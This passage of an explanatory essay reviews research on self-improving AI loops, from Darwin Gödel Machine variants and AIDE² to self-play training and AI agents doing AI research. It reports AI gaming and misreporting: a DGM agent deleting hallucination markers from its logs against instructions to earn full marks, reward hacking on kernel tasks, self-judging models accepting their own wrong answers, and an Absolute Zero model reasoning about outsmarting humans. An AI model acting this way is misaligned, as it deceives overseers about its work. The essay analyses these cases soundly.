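The first control suggests that later agents made better edits than the original would have made, but it compares whole runs and is not a swap test. The 2025 work assumed that a better coder is also a better self-improver, and nobody had tested this directly.

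A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model use, so new agents were tested in stages to save money. Later work has also tried to improve the search method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that changes how the loop picks parents. The DGM favours agents that score well themselves, but an agent can be good at coding tasks and still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, which is closer to selecting for the ability to produce better agents. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, edits its tools while working on a task rather than in a separate round of self-modification.

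The DGM also produced an agent that cheated on its evaluation. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to try to stop agents from hallucinating, particularly by reporting that they had used a tool when they hadn't. The scoring program searched the agent's logs for certain markers. One version of the agent removed the markers, against its instructions, so the program found no hallucinations and gave it full marks. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, lists this with similar cases from other systems and concludes that hidden tests and private scores prevent such cheating better than forbidding it in the prompt.

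### An improver that can edit itself

The DGM cannot edit the step that turns test logs into a suggestion for what to build next. Its designers wrote that step for coding, and it works badly on other kinds of task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the unmodified DGM on predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training. Its median score on held-out tests was zero for both tasks. After the researchers rewrote the suggestion step by hand for these tasks, the DGM scored 0.590 and 0.348, respectively.

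Hyperagents was an attempt to automate that work by putting the task agent and the meta-agent in one program that the meta-agent can rewrite. After 100 iterations it scored 0.710 on paper decisions and 0.372 on the robot task, with no hand-written changes for either. Neither result is significantly better than the customised DGM's. The starting score of zero on paper decisions is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format, and some of the early progress came from fixing that.

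The changes to the meta-agent resemble ordinary research practices. The rewritten meta-agent logs scores across versions, calculates whether they are rising or falling, and keeps notes. According to one note, version 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately, at 63%, but was too harsh and accepted only a quarter of the papers. Version 64 was better balanced and almost as accurate. By version 66, the agent was accepting 94% of papers and accuracy had fallen to 52%, so the next edit restored clear criteria for rejection.

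To find out whether such habits make a better improver, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved agents from finished runs to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta-agent, gave it 50 iterations to improve a task agent, and measured the gain on held-out problems. The November 2026 version of the paper also moves the task agent and the meta-agent separately, to show which of them matters:

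| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain over five runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| The meta-agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

With the same task agent and number of iterations, the evolved meta-agent did far better than the original. This is very nearly a swap test, except that equal iterations may not use the same amount of computing. It is also good evidence that a loop can learn something about improvement that is useful in other fields.

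The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because the starting agent again scored zero by failing to produce grades in the right format, and the original meta-agent usually hadn't fixed even that after 50 iterations. The evolved meta-agent is clearly better at getting a crude agent to work in an unfamiliar field, but this doesn't show that it is better at improving a good one.

The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When both meta-agents kept editing themselves for 200 iterations, the systems that started from evolved agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. In another run, an evolved meta-agent raised the accuracy of a strong human-built grader on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

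Hyperagents still can't change its tests, and a fixed test limits how much a system can improve itself. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) says that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which a Cambridge team built with collaborators from NVIDIA and Flower Labs, addresses this by letting the evaluators evolve too, though that increases the risk of evaluator drift.

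### AIDE² and the ignition test

The startup Weco AI built AIDE² to improve an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target score or finding faster heuristics for a scheduling problem. This inner agent repeatedly edits a program to improve the program's score. An outer agent edits the inner agent's code, runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps the edit if the average result beats the previous best.

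Srikanth and colleagues built in two protections against false gains. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the programs it writes, so a new version can't score higher just by spending more. The inner agent also sees only a public score, while the outer loop selects using a private score from data hidden from that agent.

Over eight days the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human engineering, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. That agent also served as the outer agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The loop also found improvements in two further complete runs, accepting two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the main run.

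The first version of the inner agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version sorts drafts by approach (cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and three others) and shifts its effort towards the approaches that are working, while still trying the others. Every five steps, it takes the best program so far and tries a different approach on it.

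The agent's memory also changed. At first, each prompt for a new draft or an improvement contained the full history of earlier attempts. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and adds a list of recurring errors only when at least 15% of its programs have been crashing. Prompts became 7 times shorter on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

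Nobody knows how much each change contributed. One added rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on finished runs, it never changed a choice. Another edit patched the scoring script for one task, where a single failed test case had made the script crash on all of them. Srikanth and colleagues correctly point out that the patch repaired the fault rather than exploiting it, but it may also account for some of the rise in the private score, since fewer evaluations would have crashed. The results on outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence.

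Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, and The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) repeated the claim the next day. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives more detail. Weco placed the result at Level 1 of its own scale, "Net Positive". Level 2, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to be a better improver than its predecessor, and Weco said it had not reached that level and was not near an intelligence explosion. Noqta reports all this but still concludes that AIDE² has shown that an AI system "can improve its own improvement machinery", which the ignition test was meant to establish and did not.

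The September paper describes the ignition test, the swap test that Srikanth and colleagues reported as inconclusive. Six runs of 50 steps began with the inner agent from step 47 of the main run. In three of them, a copy of that agent also replaced Weco's human-engineered agent in the outer loop. The other three kept the human-engineered agent there. The evolved agent reached its final performance in about 20 steps and the human-engineered one in about 40, but their final results were almost equal, and individual runs varied widely. Settling the question would take more runs, each followed by a full set of outside tests, which Srikanth and colleagues say would cost too much.

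Weco's headline is consistent with the paper only because of how Weco uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Srikanth and colleagues apply it to any loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits, as happens in AIDE². If RSI requires the system to get better at making improvements, the evidence is a comparison of three runs with three others, which ended in a tie.

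### A large gain in a small part

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves other programs but does not change its own code. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it puts some high-scoring programs into a prompt, Gemini models suggest edits, and the scoring function runs the edited versions. AlphaEvolve then adds the best versions to the database for later rounds.

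AlphaEvolve's database resembles the DGM's archive, but the programs in it don't write the next edits. Finding a better sorting routine therefore doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding routines. A program can have that effect if it helps to build AI. *From AGI to ASI* mentions faster methods of matrix multiplication and improvements to chip circuits already in production. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. One of those discoveries went into the code that trains Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on.

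AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel about 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

The difference comes from how much of the training time the kernel used. Call that share f, and let s be the factor by which the kernel speeds up. If training took 1 unit of time before, and nothing else changes, it now takes

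(1 − f) + f/s

and the saving is f × (1 − 1/s). Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For a kernel that is 23% faster, s is 1.23, so the kernel's own running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7%. For total training time to fall by 1%,

f ≈ 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

So the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Because the 1% figure is rounded, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%, but the conclusion is the same across that range.

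The kernel accounts for 5.3% of training time, so even eliminating its running time would shorten training by only that much. If AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster ten times in a row, it would run about eight times as fast. Someone who tracked only the kernel would see steady exponential progress, but total training time would fall by only 4.7%. A single 23% speedup in a component that took half of the training time would save 9.3%.

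Training is only one part of developing a model. A 100-day run would now finish a day earlier, but collecting data, trying out ideas and testing the finished model would take as long as before. Saving one per cent of a very large computing bill can still be worth a lot of money, and many small savings in different places add up. But the effect of a faster component on overall AI progress depends as much on its share of the work as on its speed-up.

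A gain in a component can also disappear when the component goes into a larger program. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by giving AIDE²'s agents kernel-writing tasks that were not used in the main run. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then measured how much of the speed-up remained when the kernels were used in programs that train three kinds of neural network. They classed 55% of the first agent's 38 results as reward hacking, meaning that the isolated score improved without a matching improvement in real use. The figure was 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one. (In July, Weco had reported 63%, 34% and 42%.) The decline from the first agent to the final one is encouraging because the loop never selected for gains that carry over, but reward hacking still affected nearly a third of the final agent's results.

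*SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) used automated research loops to make the agent program Pi cheaper to use. Four changes were kept, including a better way of compressing old context and a way of delegating reading. On 51 tasks, performance stayed about the same while the number of tokens passing through the model fell by 45% to 49%, though the cost fell by only about a third.

### Which gains carried over

Most of the improved scaffolds still helped when researchers changed the model. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its scaffold produced a bigger gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%. Han's changes to Pi saved tokens with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The main counterexample is STOP, whose self-editing failed with weaker models. This suggests that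 a model needs a certain level of ability before it can make useful changes to an improver.

Gains also carried over between programming languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of the DGM only on Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well on other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

Results across benchmarks were less even. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, close to the 30.7% solved by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, while the agent that evolved on SWE-bench reached 50.0%. One plausible reason is that working through a large project takes more skills than writing a solution in a single file, so practice on SWE-bench covers more of the skills needed for Polyglot than the reverse.

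AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four outside benchmarks. Some of its largest gains came on a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem that had played no part in selection. But the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on weather and on machine-learning engineering, even though the final agent scored higher inside the loop.

Skill at making improvements has carried over much less often. AIDE²'s evolved agent was not clearly better as an outer agent, even on the tasks it evolved on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave improvers from the customised DGM 50 iterations on mathematics grading. These had done well on paper decisions and robot rewards, but their median gain on grading was zero, the same as for an improver that had never evolved. Only the hyperagents, which could rewrite their own method of improvement, carried over anything useful.

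## Models that train on their own outputs

Other loops train the model itself, so the improvement is stored in its weights and remains when someone replaces the scaffold. These changes are harder to inspect, because people can't read an update to billions of numbers as they would an edited file. A developer can restore the old weights, but can't easily remove one bad change and keep the rest.

### The basic recipe

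In the simplest loop, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 100 problems:

| Problems | Chance of success per attempt | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 80% | 256 of 320 |
| 40 medium | 10% | 32 of 320 |
| 20 hard | 0% | 0 of 160 |

The model's average accuracy is 36%. Training on the 288 correct answers makes it more likely to reason in the ways that worked. If its success rate rises to 90% on the easy problems and 30% on the medium ones, the average becomes 48%, and the next round has more correct answers to train on. The chance that eight attempts at a medium problem include at least one correct answer rises from 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) to 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). The hard problems will still yield no correct answers until the model learns something from the other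 problems that helps it solve them.

If the checker accepts one in ten wrong answers, it lets through about 29 of them along with the 32 correct answers on the medium problems. Its errors do the most damage on the hard problems, where the model has the most to learn, because all 16 answers it accepts there are wrong.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who later built STOP, introduced this recipe in 2022 under the name STaR. Their model wrote out its reasoning, and the loop kept any reasoning that ended in the right answer, including some lucky guesses. Many later systems use reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less likely. Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, grade their own answers and train on the ones they rate highest, which should improve both their answers and their grading. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted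 training loop that was genuinely recursive. They also trace the field's typical failure, in which a model rewards its own mistakes, to this loop.

### Self-play with a code checker

STaR needs a supply of problems with known answers. In self-play, the model also sets the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model both set and solve problems about short Python programs. The model proposes a program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The system then hides one of these three parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that matches a set of examples, some of which it can't see. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

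The model receives a reward for each correct answer it gives as solver. As proposer, it receives a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem the solver gets right once in ten attempts therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.9, and one it gets right half the time gives 0.5.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Its average across code and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. The "zero" in the name means people supplied no practice problems, but the starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

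Training ran continuously, without separate rounds. On problems like those in training, the 3B model levelled off, but the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, so the experiment didn't show where their gains end. Gains on outside benchmarks also grew with size, from 5.7 points for the 3B model to 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. Llama-3.1-8B, a different starting model, gained only 3.2 points. It also produced reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason for people to keep monitoring such loops.

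Learning to propose better problems is the part of this loop closest to recursive self-improvement (RSI), but it contributed little. In a test on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the full system raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver, and prompting the model for problems without training it to propose them, raised the average to 45.4, about four fifths of the full gain.

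### Self-play without a checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried self-play on maths questions with no program to supply the answers. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger trains to write questions on which the Solver's answers disagree. If p is the share of ten answers that match the most common one, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
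2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the label.
4. The Solver trains for 15 steps to give the labelled answers.

R-Zero's reward peaks when half the answers agree, whereas Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems the solver rarely gets right. R-Zero can't safely do the same, because when few answers agree, the question may be hard or make no sense.

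Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of Qwen3 for four rounds. The scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of the 4B model's labels that were correct according to Gemini, Google's model:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct labels (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| Round 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71% |
| Round 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56% |
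| Round 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 49% |
| Round 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42% |

The 4B model gained 6.5 points in three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first, and then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner. The 6.5-point gain uses the best of four benchmark scores, so luck may have added a little to it, but the first-round gain is far too big to be noise.

Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels aren't the whole cause of the decline, and suspect that the model also loses variety or amplifies its own biases. The questions did get harder, which makes majority-vote labels less reliable. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from round 1 scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's. But the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%.

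The version that used one model for both roles did worse. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets the correct answers by running code, so an error shared by the proposer and solver can't become a label.

R-Zero was more useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on such problems after R-Zero, it scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone. For an 8B model, the difference was 3.69 points.

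Much of the follow-up work tries to make the gains last. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes the fading gains to what it calls a diversity illusion. R-Zero's penalty compares only questions in the current batch, so the Challenger can return to old questions in later rounds. The penalty also compares wording, so it can miss questions that look different but exercise the same skill. *R-Diverse* proposes a remedy for each problem. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) and *Questioning the Questions* (2026) address the same weakness. *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge together with the Challenger and Solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reintroduces a little human guidance, and *SPADE* (2026) returns to environments that a computer can run.

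### A model that writes its own lessons

Reading a document once doesn't put its contents into a model's weights, and training on the raw text often works poorly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write better study material for itself. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit, and a copy of the model trains on that text. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model trains on the self-edits that helped most, so it learns to write more like them. The researchers settled on this simple method after finding more elaborate reinforcement learning unstable.

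Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on self-edits gave 47.0%, slightly better than training on study material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds improved the score little.

In a second experiment, each self-edit specified training settings and ways to vary the examples for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The small model used, Llama-3.2-1B, solved none of the puzzles without extra training. Its self-edits led to a correct solution 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. The test used only 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles, all chosen because they were known to be solvable with the right settings. With five self-edits per test puzzle, 72.5% is 29 successes in 40 attempts.

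SEAL trains a model to get better at improving a model, so it comes closer to recursive self-improvement than ordinary training on problems does. But the same model writes the self-edits and learns from them, so after the outer loop it may write better self-edits or just learn more from any self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues point out that one model could teach another. With that setup, researchers could test whether the self-edits themselves had improved by having the teacher from before the outer loop and the teacher from after it each write self-edits for identical copies of the original model.

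The method takes a lot of compute, because judging a self-edit means training a copy of the model. The puzzle experiment tried 15 self-edits for each training puzzle, which meant training 165 copies in each round. Self-edits are also limited to supplying data and settings to an update method that people fixed in advance. The same limit applies in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses Qwen3-8B, although the paper notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

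### How these loops fail

Zhou tested self-judging with Qwen3-4B. The model answered school maths questions without room to reason at length, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose while its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed flat. The final gap between the two was about 74 points.

The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so the risk is greatest with weak models and hard problems. When the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. The gap also doesn't appear in every run. Three of five runs with Google's Gemma-3-12B drifted, so a single run without drift is weak evidence that other runs won't drift.

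Several obvious remedies failed. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Training against a panel of three judges taught the model to satisfy all three. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one worked, cutting false acceptances to 1.2%. A judge that answers first accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, and this judge could solve 93% of the problems.

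Zhou trained a model using a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problems. On programming tasks, solving the problem first made the smallest judge slightly worse at judging, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

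**The questions become less varied.** When a Challenger finds one kind of question that earns a high reward, training rewards it for writing more of the same. The benchmark score may hold up for a while even as the questions require fewer and fewer different skills, so the questions themselves need checking. Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered its maths average from 49.1 to 45.8, which shows that even a crude measure of variety helps.

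**Rare material disappears.** If 1% of a model's outputs contain an unusual construction, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none. A new model trained only on a sample without the construction may never produce it, and then later models trained only on that model's outputs can't learn it either. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs first lost the rare cases and then degenerated, a process known as model collapse.

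The usual remedy is to keep mixing in real data. Chen and colleagues describe theoretical work that similarly concludes that a loop degenerates if the share of information from outside falls towards zero. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough. A checker also supplies outside information, so a loop that discards wrong answers does not face the same risk as one that trains on everything it writes.

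Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, which tests on only the newest passage would not have shown.

A reliable checker doesn't prevent every kind of decline. In a coding experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reward depended on whether the program worked, yet success rates climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard safeguards did not stop the collapse. One keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and the other protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Other loops decline because they run for too long. In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a system called DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and its finance score fell from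 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. Developers can limit the damage by auditing every round and going back to an earlier version, chosen by its performance on separate tasks.

### New abilities or hidden ones?

A model that improves from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may have learned to do something new or become more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. It can already solve the problem, but too rarely to be much use to someone who asks only once.

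In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems with the original models. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many attempts. Training made the models produce good solutions more often, but the original models could already produce nearly all of those solutions, and some others became harder to find.

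More recent results also suggest that a model's usual score can be far below what it can do. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 method that improves code generation by training a model on its own samples without a checker. In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B scored about 21% without extended reasoning and 93% on the same test with it. The model received no training between the two measurements, yet the difference is many times larger than any gain from R-Zero.

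R-Zero's results are also consistent with this view. Most of the gain came in the first 15 steps, and about a third of it appeared even when the questions came from an untrained Challenger. The 4B model was still improving when roughly half its labels were wrong, which is hard to explain if it was learning new mathematics from them.

The best 2025 evidence on the other side comes from NVIDIA's ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. AlphaZero is an older precedent. It began with only the rules of its games and reached superhuman play by playing itself. Self-play can clearly create abilities when every game has a definite result and the system can play millions of them.

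These findings can all be true. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while long training on tasks the model was bad at can extend them. The models in the Tsinghua and NVIDIA experiments didn't set their own problems, so the results don't establish which effect Absolute Zero or R-Zero had. There are also limits to what models can learn this way. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 result on a class of search procedures that models can carry out but can't learn by training on written examples.

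The distinction may matter little to someone buying or building a system, since raising a success rate from 1% to 50% can make a product possible. But it matters a great deal for whether the loop can continue. If training makes the model more reliable on the medium problems in the opening example without making any of the hard ones solvable, the loop stops once the medium problems are solved.

### Learning from use

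As far as developers disclose, most deployed language models keep the same weights between releases, so they don't train on each day's work. When a model seems to learn from use, it is usually drawing on saved notes, retrieved documents or earlier parts of the conversation. Some companies do retrain models on user feedback, but that feedback measures what people liked, which isn't always what was correct.

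Chen and colleagues found 87 papers on test-time training, in which a model updates its weights while it is in use. Some designs train briefly on the question at hand. Others turn reasoning that would normally be discarded into small, lasting memories, or give the model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into its weights. The published tests cover particular tasks and methods, and there is little public evidence on how a widely used model would behave after months of such updates.

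Saving lessons as text avoids the risk to the weights, but models have been poor at writing them. On SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions the models wrote themselves brought no measurable gain. Several newer systems test such instructions and then revise them, an approach that again depends on having a good test.

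Learning from everyday use is harder than training on maths because most requests have no answer key, the mix of tasks changes, and an update that helps one user may harm another. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which agents that kept learning became less capable and less safe, even without an attacker. A company that lets a deployed model learn would therefore need to retest the model's old skills and safety behaviour after each update, as well as whatever the update was meant to improve.

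## AI agents that carry out AI research

AI companies also give agents research work, such as speeding up training code, testing new training methods and planning studies. The agents work on other models or programs, but their findings can be used to build their successors. Their results range from far better than a skilled person's to unusable, depending largely on how much of the problem people settled before the agents started.

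### Working towards a fixed score

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

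Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a real-world speed-up, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The human figure also measures how long a person takes to reach one level, not how far that person could get in a month. Comparing the models with each other is safer because they all faced the same test, and their results on it improved greatly over eleven months.

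METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people did a similar job with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

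Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote autoresearch, a script of about 630 lines that automates this kind of research. A language model edits training code and runs an experiment, and the script keeps the edit only if the result improves. The Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 (2026) reports in *当AI研究员跑了十二周* that engineers on Amazon's book recommendation team put autoresearch into production in early 2026.

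The same loop can work outside machine learning if someone can express success as a number. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, tried it on file compression, with one number to improve and several pass-or-fail constraints. Without the constraints, an agent could make files smaller by throwing data away. Smith also notes that most of the projects he has worked on can't be improved so smoothly. People usually finish the work, see how it does in the real world and then decide what to try next, and they can easily spend a long time refining the wrong approach.

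The AI company Prime Intellect has published detailed figures for a public contest of this type. The nanoGPT speedrun challenges people to train a small language model as efficiently as they can. This version concerns the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of data. Lower scores are better. The contest's baseline is 3,290, and the best human entry scored 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models working without human help. These are the best runs of four of them:

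| Model | Score after 24 hours | Final score | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 improved the baseline by 564 points out of a possible 690, and half of that improvement came on the first day. The number of experiments doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than Fable 5 but improved the baseline by less than half as much. The runs lasted different lengths of time, so the 24-hour scores are a fairer comparison. At 24 hours, Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

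None of these runs beat the human record, although Anthropic describes Claude as "superhuman" at optimising code within a clearly defined experiment. Both can be true, because Anthropic compared Claude with one skilled person working for part of a day, while Prime Intellect compared its agents with the best human result in a public contest. The contest figures don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026.

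Agents have also become good at reproducing published research. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an agent receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's essay reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Tests like this soon stop distinguishing between the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

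### An open problem with a clear score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project that, unlike reproducing a paper, required agents to come up with new ideas as well as test them. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Safety researchers care about this problem because it is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which may one day be necessary.

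Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher's own accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers:

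performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling 80%. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. In the illustration above, the researchers would have got the student to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000 for model use and training, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

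Each agent had its own workspace, and all of them shared a forum for findings, a store of code, and a server that scored their predictions without revealing the correct answers. The agents designed all the experiments themselves. One method, which scored 0.75, checked whether the teacher's labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, and trained only on the half that fitted best. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how likely each label was to be wrong, correcting the labels, and training on the corrected set. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful approaches to fail.

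People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing how much weight each training example receives. Without those hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. In preliminary runs, however, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps did worse than agents with no set workflow, which tended to try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

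The agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 were not achieved under equal conditions, because the researchers were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had more time. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. It is impressive that $18,000 worth of agents got much further on this problem than two people did in a week of tuning, but the result doesn't show how the agents would compare with researchers who had the same time and freedom.

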